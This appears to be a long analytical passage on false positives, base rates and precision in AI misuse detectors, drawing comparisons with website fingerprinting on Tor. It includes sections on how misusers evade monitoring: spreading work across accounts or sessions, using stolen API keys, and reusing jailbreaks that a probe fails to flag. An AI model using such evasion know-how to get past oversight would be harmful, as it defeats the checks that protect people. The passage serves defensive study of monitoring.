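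An AI provider has no equally powerful source, but it has some information from outside the conversation. It might find that a flagged account shares a payment card with one it has already banned for writing malware. If 20% of correct flags and 0.1% of false ones had such a match, finding one would multiply the odds that a flag was correct by 200. But requiring a match for every flag would lose 80% of the misuse the classifier caught. The provider would do better to use matches to decide which flags to look at first.

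### Human review and its workload

People can also provide a second opinion. OpenAI's reviewers consider a user's behaviour over time as well as the flagged conversation, because automated systems may pick up a worrying signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". OpenAI also combines automated detection with human reviewers to find biological misuse, according to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*.

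Reviewers can check only a limited number of flags. In a hypothetical example, a provider receives 50 million messages a day, of which 500 are misuse. Its first classifier has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 0.05%. A second classifier keeps 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. Reviewers then uphold 90% of the remaining correct flags and 1% of the remaining false ones, spending three minutes on each flag.

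| Stage | Misuse | Harmless messages | Share that is misuse | Hours to review everything left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 500 | 50 million | 0.001% | 2.5 million |
| After the first classifier | 450 | 25,000 | 1.8% | 1,270 |
| After the second classifier | 405 | 1,250 | 24% | 83 |
| After human review | 365 | 13 | 97% | |

If each reviewer reads flags for six hours a day, the provider needs about 14 reviewers. Without the second classifier, it would need about 210. Those 210 reviewers would uphold 405 correct flags and 250 false ones, so precision would be only 62%.

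The second classifier also protects privacy by cutting the number of harmless messages that reviewers read from 25,000 a day to 1,250. Reviewers often read the surrounding conversation as well. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user data and requires them to work in secure systems, but they are still strangers reading the conversations of people who did nothing wrong.

Each stage misses some misuse, so the three together catch 73% of it, compared with 90% for the first classifier alone. A provider could recover some of the missed misuse by making the second classifier more lenient, but this would give the reviewers more work.

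The 1% error rate assumed for reviewers is probably too low. Two classifiers have already wrongly flagged the 1,250 harmless messages that reach them, and many of these will look suspicious to a person too. If reviewers wrongly upheld 10% of them, 125 false flags would remain and precision would be 74%. Reviewers are more likely to correct a mistake if they have information the classifiers lacked, such as what the user has been working on for the past month.

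Human review is also too slow to decide whether a chatbot should answer, since a user won't wait hours for a reply. A cascade of classifiers can make that decision while the model is still writing. Reviewers are more useful for bans and police referrals, which can usually wait for someone to read the case. An imminent threat leaves less time, so the provider has to review the most urgent flags first.

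## Adding up evidence over a session or an account

Reviewers can look at a user's behaviour over time, and software can do something similar by adding up flags. If the provider waits for several flags before responding, further messages help it tell misusers from users who were wrongly flagged once, whereas stopping a session at the first flag makes a false alarm more likely with every message.

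### When one flag stops the session

Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share f of harmless turns, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it interrupts a harmless session of n turns is then

1 − (1 − f)^n

| FPR per turn | 10 turns | 200 turns | 2,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% |

With an FPR of 0.01% per turn, a detector interrupts about one in fifty harmless sessions of 200 turns. When the share of harmless sessions interrupted is small, it roughly equals the number of turns times the per-turn FPR, so a provider that wants to interrupt at most 1% of these sessions needs an FPR of about 0.005% per turn.

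The detector also gets more chances to catch misuse. If recall is 50% per turn, a session with five harmful turns has a 97% chance of at least one flag. But if only one 200-turn session in 10,000 has five harmful turns, about 0.5% of the sessions the detector interrupts will be misuse.

One remedy is to set the threshold on whole sessions instead of single messages. Alfano and colleagues did this for the Iris probe because one false flag can interrupt an otherwise harmless session. They started with separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's responses, since the probe scores harmless requests and harmless responses differently. They then moved both thresholds by the same amount until the probe met the 5% (or 1%) false-alarm limit on harmless validation conversations.

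At the 5% setting, Iris flagged 5.44% of harmless test conversations but only 0.80% of the chunks in them. The published rates imply about 370 false flags, in 188 of the 3,454 harmless conversations. If these flags had been spread at random, they would have hit about 350 conversations. They clustered partly because long conversations have more chunks to flag. Estimating the number of interruptions by multiplying the rate per chunk would therefore have given too high a figure. Setting the threshold on whole conversations accounts for this clustering automatically.

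It works only for sessions about as long as those in the validation set, which had a median length of about 19,000 tokens and a maximum of 221,000. Alfano and colleagues also ran Iris on 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the longest just over a million tokens, and compared six groups by length. Among sessions longer than 128,000 tokens, Iris interrupted a smaller share than two other probes did. This evidence is weak, because Iris flagged only 18 of the 3,217 sessions at the 5% setting, and the group of longest sessions contained 339. Even if all 18 had been in that group, Iris would have flagged only 5.3% of it.

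Three language models that judged each coding session as a whole flagged between zero and three sessions at the same setting. They judged each session once, or a few times for the very longest, so longer sessions added few chances for error. This method can't stop a session in progress because it judges only finished sessions.

Long sessions also make misuse harder to find. In conversations from automated red teaming, every detector became worse at separating harmful chunks from harmless ones as more text came before them. Iris remained the best detector throughout. However, only 29 conversations had harmful or harmless chunks with more than 128,000 tokens before them, and the later chunks may also have differed in content.

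A detector can have high recall per session and still detect misuse late. Iris flagged 94% of the 2,828 harmful test conversations at some point, but only 66% by the end of the first harmful chunk. The first flag came before that chunk in 279 conversations, within it in 1,586, and later in 795. The 94% figure is more useful to a provider that wants to find the account afterwards, but 66% matters more if the first harmful answer could do the damage.

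The best training labels also depend on the use. Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes with either one label per chunk or one label per conversation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes trained on conversation labels were slightly better at picking out harmful conversations (0.958 against 0.947 in one comparison) but far worse at picking out the harmful requests within them (0.641 against 0.900).

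### Smoothing out isolated peaks

A probe that scores every token has the same problem on a smaller scale. A reply of 1,000 tokens gives it 1,000 chances to produce one stray high score, and one flag blocks the rest of the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two training changes that address this problem in Anthropic's probe.

The first is to average the probe's log-odds over 16 neighbouring tokens. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +10, the average is about −3.1, and the system lets the reply continue. If all 16 tokens have a slightly suspicious score of +1, the average is +1. In use, Anthropic replaces the 16-token window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so that the system has to store only one number.

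The second change is to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe must give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm throughout that paragraph.

Anthropic instead weights each token's error by the exponential of its smoothed score, so a token at +3 counts about 400 times as much as one at −3. In the exchange that turns harmful, the probe can score the opening low and add almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless exchange, any high peak in the score dominates the loss, so training strongly pushes it down.

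Anthropic tested the two changes on recorded attacks, again at a fixed refusal rate. Each change alone reduced the number of missed attacks, and using both reduced it the most.

Sixteen tokens are only about a dozen words, so smoothing over them can't remove a false alarm that lasts for a whole paragraph about how a virus spreads. Some probes may not need smoothing. Alfano and colleagues tried averaging over four tokens, but the version of Iris that did best on their validation data used no averaging. Iris keeps a running memory of the conversation, which probably has some of the same effect as averaging.

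### Looking for people instead of visits

Wang asked whether an attacker who watches 1,000 page loads could tell if someone habitually visits sensitive pages. The attacker counts the page loads flagged as sensitive and compares the total with a threshold. Wang set the threshold halfway between the count expected from someone who visits sensitive pages at a given rate and the count expected from someone who never does, so the attacker has to guess the rate in advance.

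With its confidence rule, the Ha-kFP attack identified 63% of people whose visits to sensitive pages made up 0.2% of their page loads, and 99% of those for whom the share was 1%. It wrongly identified no one. The unmodified attack found fewer of the people who rarely visited sensitive pages, and it wrongly identified between 25% and 43% of innocent people.

The unmodified attack had a false positive rate of about 3.6%, so an innocent person would get about 36 false flags in 1,000 page loads, typically give or take six. Ten sensitive visits add only about nine flags, not much more than this random variation. One sensitive visit adds about one flag, so the attacker can do little better than guess whether it happened.

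The improved attack succeeded mainly because it raised almost no false flags, and counting contributed little. Its recall was 0.38, which gives a 62% chance of flagging at least one of two sensitive visits and a 99% chance of flagging at least one of ten. Wang reports almost exactly these results.

Although the attack made no false identifications, its FPR could still be as high as 0.0048%, the Wilson limit. At that rate, it would falsely flag 4.7% of innocent people at least once over 1,000 page loads each. If one person in 1,000 made ten sensitive visits, an attacker who acted on a single flag could be right only 2% of the time.

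If the attacker required two flags at the same FPR, only 0.11% of innocent people would get two, and the attacker would still catch 94% of people who made ten sensitive visits. Precision would rise from 2% to 46%. For someone who made only two sensitive visits, however, the attacker would have to flag both, which happens 14% of the time.

### An account with a thousand messages

The same approach can make a mediocre misuse detector look excellent. In an invented example, every account sends 1,000 messages a month, and one account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser, who sends 20 harmful messages and 980 harmless ones. The detector flags 50% of harmful messages and 0.1% of harmless ones. Only one message in 500,000 is harmful, so about 0.1% of the flagged messages are harmful.

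An innocent account gets one flag a month on average, and a misuser's account gets about 11. If all flags are independent, the numbers for a million accounts, 100 of them misusers', are:

| Flags required | Misusers caught | Innocent accounts caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 632,000 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 100 | 80,200 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 99.7 | 3,640 | 2.7% |
| 7 | 97.0 | 82 | 54% |
| 9 | 84.5 | 1.1 | 98.7% |

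Raising the requirement from five flags to nine lowers recall from 99.7% to 84.5% and raises precision from 2.7% to 98.7%. An account with exactly seven flags has a 6% chance of belonging to a misuser. The chance is 47% with eight flags and 92% with nine, because each extra flag in this range multiplies the odds of misuse by about 14. A provider that bans accounts above a 20% probability, as in the earlier cost example, would therefore ban accounts with eight or more flags.

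A misuser sends about 16 harmful messages on average before reaching nine flags, so the rule is useful for closing accounts but too slow for withholding dangerous answers.

A fixed limit also penalises heavy users. Someone who sends 10,000 harmless messages a month gets ten false flags on average and has a two in three chance of reaching a limit of nine. The provider should compare the number of flags with the number expected from that much harmless traffic, or count flags over a fixed number of messages. The second method has to allow for people who hide misuse by sending many harmless questions.

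### Innocent people who are flagged again and again

The 98.7% in the table depends on false flags falling on innocent accounts at random. But a nurse who asks about overdoses every day, or a security tester who asks about exploits, will collect many more false flags than a novelist or an accountant. The flags on such an account share a cause, the person's work, so a ninth flag adds very little evidence to the first eight.

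Suppose 1% of innocent accounts belong to people like these, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of their messages. For everyone else, the FPR is 0.091%, which keeps the overall rate at 0.1%. A test on single messages would give the same result as before, but the nine-flag rule now performs very differently:

| | Misusers caught | Innocent accounts caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flags spread evenly | 84.5 | 1.1 | 98.7% |
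| 1% of innocent accounts flagged more often | 84 | 6,700 | 1.2% |

Changing the number of flags required doesn't solve this. The nurses and testers average 10 flags each and the misusers about 11, so the rule mostly finds people who work in sensitive fields, and no threshold gives a precision above about 1.3%.

When one flag stops a session, clustered false flags therefore interrupt fewer sessions, although they may interrupt the same people repeatedly. But when the provider counts flags, clustering makes innocent people look like persistent misusers.

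The harmless lookalike pages that worried Perry cause the same problem in website fingerprinting. Wang visited each harmless page only once, so the data could not represent an innocent person who opens the same lookalike every morning.

A provider can reduce the problem by counting a run of flags on one subject or project as a single flag, but this also delays catching a misuser who works on one project. Verified access helps more directly, because it removes many of the professionals from the group the rule applies to.

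The provider also has to measure false alarms on whole accounts, since it can't calculate them from the FPR per message. By the rule of three, it would need to observe about 3 million innocent accounts, none of which reach nine flags, to show that at most one in a million does. A shadow deployment could supply that many accounts, and reviewers would examine only those that reach nine flags.

### Cases that counting misses

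Investigators use evidence that a count of flags leaves out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases that the company's threat intelligence team worked on between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose them for being notable, so they don't show what most misuse looks like, but a rule based on the number of flags per account would have missed several of them.

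In May 2026, a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. The application seemed to come from civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Although the classifier had blocked everything related to the request, this combination led Anthropic to investigate further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer service.

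A single flag in the account example would have been almost no evidence of misuse, but here the subject was serious enough to justify an investigation by itself because a missed case would have done so much harm. A provider can weight flags by seriousness, or send the most serious kinds to a person at once and count only the rest.

Other misusers spread their work over many accounts. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce at least 1,500 fabricated headlines, or about 50 per account. If the misuser in the example split 20 harmful messages evenly among ten accounts of 1,000 messages each, each account would average two flags, and the nine-flag rule would almost never catch any of them.

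Anthropic found a much larger version of this in campaigns to copy Claude's abilities. At its peak, a campaign that the company attributes to Alibaba generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic soon moved to another. The company now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one.

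Investigators can link accounts through shared infrastructure, reused instructions or outside tips. In one case, about 70 apparently independent news sites shared the same hosting, which led investigators to a single Claude account. In another, OpenAI warned Anthropic about a propagandist in Kenya who seemed to be returning to OpenAI's platform after earlier enforcement.

Linking accounts adds up their false flags as well as their correct ones. Ten innocent accounts in the example would average ten flags in total, so the provider needs a higher limit for groups. A weak link, such as a commercial VPN server used by thousands of people, could also group a misuser with unrelated users.

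The opposite problem arises when several people share an account. One account that Anthropic investigated was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used it for about an hour to draft a complete grant application on viruses related to smallpox. That hour would have been a tiny fraction of the account's traffic.

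Stolen access makes counting by account even less reliable. A French-speaking hacktivist used other customers' stolen API keys, the credentials that let software call a model, and rotated them so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. A detector that flagged this traffic would have been right about the misuse but would have counted it against the customers whose keys were stolen.

Adding up scores also fails when individual messages show no sign of harm. A weapons group in Yemen divided its work on guided rockets among many sessions so that none revealed the whole purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of its requests. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to obtain goods for Russian defence customers through requests for quotes and supplier searches that each looked routine.

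The clearest case is a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played the people users talked to. In two weeks, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange showed that users believed they were talking to humans. If a detector scores such messages no higher than honest role-play, adding up the scores of 2 million messages provides no more evidence of misuse than one score does.

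Evidence about who sent the requests can be misleading too. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. This suggests that even a well-chosen group of suspects can be mostly harmless. Outsiders can't calculate the precision of Anthropic's investigations, because the company doesn't say how many found no misuse.

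## Keeping precision when traffic and attackers change

A detector's recall and FPR are measured on test traffic and may not hold once it is in use, because harmless users send new kinds of requests and misusers learn what gets blocked. Researchers have tested website fingerprinting attacks on real Tor traffic, and the results range from nearly useless to very good.

### Attacks on genuine Tor traffic

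An eavesdropper near the user can't see which site the user visits, so researchers long tested their attacks on traffic they generated with automated browsers. Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, were the first to use real Tor visits with known destinations. They ran an exit relay, the last relay in the chain, which can see the domain being visited but not who is visiting it. To protect users, they replaced the domains with irreversible pseudonyms. For each visit, their classifier guessed the site and then learned from the right answer.

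In one week of July 2020, Cherubin and colleagues observed 3.9 million visits to 671,149 sites. Their classifier's accuracy was above 95% when it monitored five popular sites, but below 80% for 25 sites and about 60% for the full list of roughly 100. On a second list, which included less popular sites, it also averaged about 60%, but it missed more than three-quarters of the visits to 262 of the 307 sites. The average was raised by one site with over 15,000 visits, which the classifier almost always recognised. They suspect that these recorded visits were actually Tor Browser checking for updates.

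In another week, they compared training on automated visits with training on real ones, using average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall). On the easiest of ten sets of five sites, average precision was 0.03 with automated visits and 0.52 with real ones. Each site had at least 100 of the 1.18 million visits, so r was at most about 2,400. An average precision of 0.52 is respectable at that base ratio, but on the sixth-best set it was only 0.02.

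Shadbeh and colleagues were more optimistic. In their study of more than 800,000 recorded page loads, Deep Fingerprinting had a recall of 0.922 and, as calculated earlier, a precision of about 0.21 at r = 1,000. A stricter threshold would raise precision. At an FPR of about 0.05%, the attack still had an error rate below 25% on more than 71% of the monitored pages. If overall recall at that FPR was 0.75, precision at r = 1,000 would be about 0.60.

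Shadbeh and colleagues think the earlier attack failed because of how it was trained. It used traffic from an exit relay, where only the domain is visible, so all the pages of a site had to share one label, and some sites had as few as ten training examples. Traffic also looks somewhat different at the exit than at the entry, where an attacker would use the classifier. Shadbeh and colleagues instead trained on automated visits to the exact pages they monitored, recorded at the entry relay.

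However, they also tested on automated visits to those pages, and only the harmless traffic came from real users. The recall of 0.922 therefore applies to uninterrupted, automated page loads, not to people who stop a page halfway or click around. This difference may matter a lot. According to Lantern's online summary of a 2026 paper by Song and colleagues, classifiers trained and tested on scripted browsing were up to 98.9% accurate, but their accuracy fell below 10% when tested on human browsing.

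Training on human traffic did not fully solve the problem. In a test with ten sites, Deep Fingerprinting's accuracy was 78% for users it had seen in training and 49% for a user it had not. The classifiers' recall fell faster than their precision. Adding browsing simulated by language-model agents raised one classifier's accuracy on unseen users from 50% to 85%. These figures are accuracies among a few known sites, so they don't show what precision would be if sensitive visits were rare.

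*Beyond a Single Perspective* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks on GTT23, a collection of genuine Tor traffic. The best attack had a precision of 0.503 at r = 1 and 0.363 at r = 5. These values imply that the attack was only about five times as likely to flag a monitored visit correctly as to flag a harmless one. At r = 1,000, its precision would be about 0.005. The attacks were trained on only about 100 visits to each monitored site and 5,000 to others, so an attacker with more training data might do better.

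Training on more harmless traffic does help, as Wang also found. When Shadbeh and colleagues increased the number of real harmless training examples from 2,000 to 20,000, Deep Fingerprinting's FPR at a recall of 0.9 fell from about 0.8% to 0.2%. That would raise precision at r = 1,000 from about 10% to 31%. A provider has far more harmless traffic to train on than any of these researchers had.

### Very low false positive rates on video

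Richer data can allow much lower FPRs. In *Improved Open-World Fingerprinting Increases Threat to Streaming Video Privacy*, Walsh, Barton and Kölsch tried to recognise 60 Vimeo videos from four minutes of encrypted traffic. Their test included 64,000 other videos that were not in the classifier's training data.

The standard method trains one neural network and applies a threshold to its highest score. Walsh and colleagues tried several ways to make the network less sure of itself on unfamiliar videos:

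- **Bayesian averaging** learns a range of plausible values for the network's weights, draws ten versions of the network from that range and averages their predictions.
- **Mixup** trains the network on blends of two examples, with labels blended in the same proportion.
- **None-of-the-above padding** adds artificial training examples that lie close to the monitored videos but carry the label "unmonitored".

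The table shows the FPR of the standard method and of the best combination in each case.

| Connection | Recall | Standard FPR | Best FPR | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encrypted web (HTTPS) | 0.5 | 0.00102% | 0.00008% | 92% |
| Ordinary encrypted web (HTTPS) | 0.9 | 0.0156% | 0.0036% | 77% |
| Tor | 0.5 | 0.0025% | 0.00063% | 75% |
| Tor | 0.9 | 1.42% | 0.94% | 34% |

An FPR of 0.00008% would be excellent for a misuse detector. With a recall of 0.5, 86% of its flags would be correct at r = 100,000. But r is much higher on large video platforms. Walsh and colleagues assumed that people are equally likely to watch any video, which makes r roughly the number of videos divided by 60. Precision is then 50% on a platform with 37.5 million videos and 20% on one with 150 million, about the number of videos of at least four minutes on Vimeo in 2023. YouTube had some ten billion videos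 in 2022, about a third of them that long, so precision there would be around 1%.

The 92% reduction is also less certain than it looks, because it rests on few false positives. Walsh and colleagues trained and tested each method 20 times, so each made 1.28 million classifications of unmonitored videos. The published rates correspond to 13 false positives for the standard method and one for the best. Even if the classifications were independent, the upper Wilson limit on the best method's false positive rate would be about 0.0004%, and its precision with 37.5 million videos could be as low as 15%.

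The results also depended on where the traffic came from. Walsh and colleagues trained simpler classifiers on streams recorded in ten places around the world. For HTTPS traffic, each classifier distinguished the 60 monitored videos with more than 99% accuracy, wherever the test streams came from, so a test on those videos alone would have shown almost no effect of location. But on unmonitored videos streamed in the western United States, a classifier trained on streams from Africa had an FPR 50 times that of one trained on local streams.

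### New networks, old training data and padding

Some attacks fail badly when the network changes. Robust Fingerprinting, a newer attack that relies on timing, had a precision of 0.969 and a recall of 0.958 at r = 10 on a standard laboratory data set. When Shadbeh and colleagues trained it on visits from Australia and tested it on visits from Canada, precision fell to 0.089 and recall to 0.031. Deep Fingerprinting, which uses only cell direction, did well in the same test. Training on visits from both countries restored Robust Fingerprinting's performance.

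A misuse detector could fail in a similar way. If most of the malware requests in its training data came through one coding tool, it might learn to recognise that tool's formatting. It would then raise false alarms on the tool's honest users and miss misusers who switch tools.

Web pages also change over time. Shadbeh and colleagues trained Robust Fingerprinting once, fixed its threshold and tested it again six months later from the same place. Recall fell from 0.955 to 0.673, while precision at r = 10 fell only from 0.989 to 0.857. Their conclusion that its flags remained mostly reliable holds only at a low r. The reported FPR rose by about 0.8 percentage points from near zero, which at r = 1,000 would lower precision from at least 47% to about 7%.

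Tor's designers can also change the traffic deliberately with padding defences, which add dummy cells to make a page's pattern harder to recognise. In a test with 95 sites, Deng and colleagues applied one of three such defences, chosen at random, to each visit. Deep Fingerprinting, which is more than 98% accurate on undefended traffic, reached 70% accuracy. Robust Fingerprinting, which counts cells within short time windows, still reached 96%. A defence that confuses one classifier may therefore have little effect on another that uses different features. The test had no unmonitored sites, so it doesn't show how much padding raises the FPR.

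A change made for other reasons can also work as a defence. Tor introduced Conflux to reduce congestion. It splits a page's traffic between two routes, so an attacker who runs the first relay on one route sees only part of that traffic. Deep Fingerprinting's precision at r = 10 fell from 0.956 to 0.558, and its recall fell from 0.922 to 0.287. Attackers could recover much of this loss by running a faster relay, because Conflux sends more traffic over the faster route.

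Padding every Tor user's traffic makes harmless and monitored pages harder to tell apart, so the FPR can rise as recall falls. When someone disguises a harmful request to a chatbot, harmless requests stay the same, so only recall falls at a fixed threshold. The FPR rises later if the provider lowers the threshold to catch the disguised requests.

### Recorded attacks and people who adapt

Developers usually measure recall on recorded attacks, which don't change in response to the detector. Real attackers can abandon an approach that gets blocked and repeat one that works. Suppose attackers use ten approaches equally often and a detector catches nine of them, so its recall is 90%. If half of the attackers who were being caught switch to the tenth approach, recall on live traffic falls to 45%, while recall on the recorded attacks stays at 90%.

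Alfano and colleagues tested Iris on recorded attacks against Reflection's Beam model. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan had tried to make the model help with 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, and 8.27% of its attempts had succeeded. At the 5% setting, Iris would have flagged about 93% of the successful attacks by the end of the model's response, leaving 0.56% of all attempts successful and unflagged.

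The attacker received no feedback from Iris, so it could not adapt. The 93% is also an average over attempts, and a misuser may need only one success. Before monitoring, the attacker had succeeded at least once with 77 of the 88 behaviours. Iris failed to flag at least one success for 16 of them. Someone who discovered those attacks could keep using them, and recall against that person would be far below 93%.

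An attacker who needed many attempts to adapt would probably be flagged along the way, since about 14 successes were flagged for every one that was not. A provider that adds up flags for each account could act on them, unless the attacker spread the attempts over many accounts.

In Google's study, every classifier that Kramár and colleagues tested missed some known jailbreaks, which are the easiest to prepare for. Testers who attack the live system and change their approach when it blocks them, as in Anthropic's paid testing, give a better estimate of recall, but only for attackers with similar skill and effort.

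Even without adaptation, a detector can perform differently on synthetic attacks and real use. With Iris at its stricter 1% setting, the results for whole conversations were:

| Source of test conversations | Recall | FPR | Precision at r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated red teaming | 92.1% | 0.21% | 30% |
| Deployment data | 72.7% | 1.32% | 5% |

The difference in precision is uncertain because the lower FPR appears to come from only three false alarms. The deployment conversations were also not a random sample of Reflection's traffic. But a provider that had tested only on automated red teaming would have expected higher recall and much higher precision than it got on deployment data.

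### A surge of attacks

The base rate of misuse can change faster than the detector does. Alfano and colleagues describe a widespread increase in cyberattacks in October 2026, now known as Black October, after AI models found critical flaws in widely used software. A provider would probably see more misuse during such a period.

In an invented example, a provider handles 10 million messages a day, and its detector has 90% recall and a 0.0009% FPR. The table applies the r-precision formula to a normal day and to several changes.

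| Situation | r | Recall | Misuse caught | Misuse missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 100,000 | 90% | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% |
| Ten times as much misuse | 10,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 | 90 | 91% |
| A tenth as much misuse | 1 million | 90% | 9 | 1 | 90 | 9% |
| Misusers evade the detector | 100,000 | 9% | 9 | 91 | 90 | 9% |
| Ten times as much misuse, and evasion | 10,000 | 9% | 90 | 910 | 90 | 50% |

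During a surge in misuse, each flag is more likely to be correct, because correct flags increase while false alarms stay the same. The provider can then justify stronger responses to the same score. It also needs more reviewers, because the number of flags rises from 180 to 990.

A fall in precision is harder to interpret, because misuse may have almost stopped or misusers may have learned to evade the detector. Either way, the provider sees 99 flags, nine of them correct, but it misses one case of misuse a day in the first situation and 91 in the second.

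The last row shows the most dangerous case. If misuse increases tenfold and recall falls to a tenth of its usual value, the provider still sees 180 flags and a precision of 50%, as on a normal day, but the number of missed cases rises from 10 to 910.

A real surge would also change the harmless traffic, because defenders ask more security questions when attacks increase. Suppose a detector flags 0.0001% of ordinary messages and 0.04% of harmless security questions, and the share of security questions rises from 1% to 5%. The overall FPR quadruples, from 0.0005% to 0.0021%. If misuse also increases tenfold, so that r falls from 100,000 to 10,000, precision still rises from 64% to 81%. But if the news brings more defenders and no extra attackers, precision falls from 64% to 30%.

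### A maintenance routine

A provider can't prevent these changes, but it can arrange to notice most of them. A reasonable routine has four parts.

1. **Keep a fixed benign sample.** Run every new version of the detector on the same large set of harmless messages, which nobody has used for training or for setting the threshold. At an FPR of 0.0009%, a set of 2 million messages produces about 18 false alarms. If a new version produces 36, the detector has almost certainly become worse on that kind of traffic. Comparing all the scores, and not just the flags, can reveal a smaller change.

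2. **Label fresh traffic every week.** Reviewers should check a random sample of new flags, which gives the current precision directly. They should also look for misuse among unflagged messages, with more labels close to the threshold. If the FPR has risen on fresh traffic but not on the fixed sample, the traffic has changed and the detector hasn't.

3. **Set alarms on the flag rate.** A detector that averages 180 flags a day will usually stay between about 140 and 220 if flags are independent. Real flags come in clusters, so the provider should set these limits from past variation. It should also track the rate separately for each subject, language and type of customer, because a rise in one group can disappear in the total.

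4. **Recalibrate for each model release.** Iris reads the activations of one particular model, so Reflection couldn't simply move the probe and its threshold to another. A provider that releases a new model should retrain its probes, replay the fixed sample through the new model and choose new thresholds. It can then run the detector in a shadow deployment before acting on its flags. A classifier that reads only text can run unchanged before and after the release, which helps separate a change in the traffic from a change in the probe.

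The flag-rate alarm would go off in every changed situation in the table except the last. The weekly check of flags would miss that one too, because precision is still 50%. Labeling random messages is unlikely to help quickly, since a sample of 10,000 would contain only about one of the 910 missed cases. The provider needs evidence that doesn't depend on the detector, such as a second detector that uses different information, outside tips, or testers who are allowed to adapt.

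The provider should add new examples of misuse to the training data, and these must include some that its own detector didn't find. Cherubin and colleagues could update their classifier after every visit because the exit relay gave them the correct label, even for visits the classifier had missed. A misuse detector retrained only on its own confirmed flags gets better at recognising the kinds of misuse it already catches, but it gets no examples of the kinds it misses.

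### Where the comparison with fingerprinting breaks down

Whether a request is misuse depends on the provider's policy, unlike whether a browser opened a page, which is a matter of fact. On the normal day in the example, suppose 60 of the 90 false alarms are requests for penetration testing. If the provider decides to count such requests as misuse, precision rises from 50% to 83% with the same flags. Precision before and after a policy change is comparable only if reviewers relabel some of the old flags under the new policy.

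Tor users get no sign that an eavesdropper has recognised a page and can do little to change how it loads, but people misusing an AI model often see at once that a request has been blocked and can phrase the next one however they like. A fingerprinting attack loses recall mostly as sites gradually change their designs, whereas a misuse detector can lose it within days if someone shares a way to evade it. Fingerprinting results are therefore a better guide to how false alarms behave than to how long a misuse detector will keep its recall.

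The provider has a major advantage over an eavesdropper because it can read a sample of the traffic it flags and count how many flags are correct. An eavesdropper who flags a visit to a forbidden page usually can't check the result, and has to estimate precision from an assumed r. The provider needs the r-precision formula mainly to plan a detector before launch and to predict its precision when the traffic changes.

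The provider can also influence the base rate by banning misusers, verifying professionals and charging for blocked requests, whereas an eavesdropper may only frighten some readers away. If these measures drive out nine-tenths of the misusers in the example, precision falls from 50% to 9%, because the detector still raises 90 false alarms a day. A manager who looked only at precision might conclude that the detector had failed and switch it off, and the misusers could then return.
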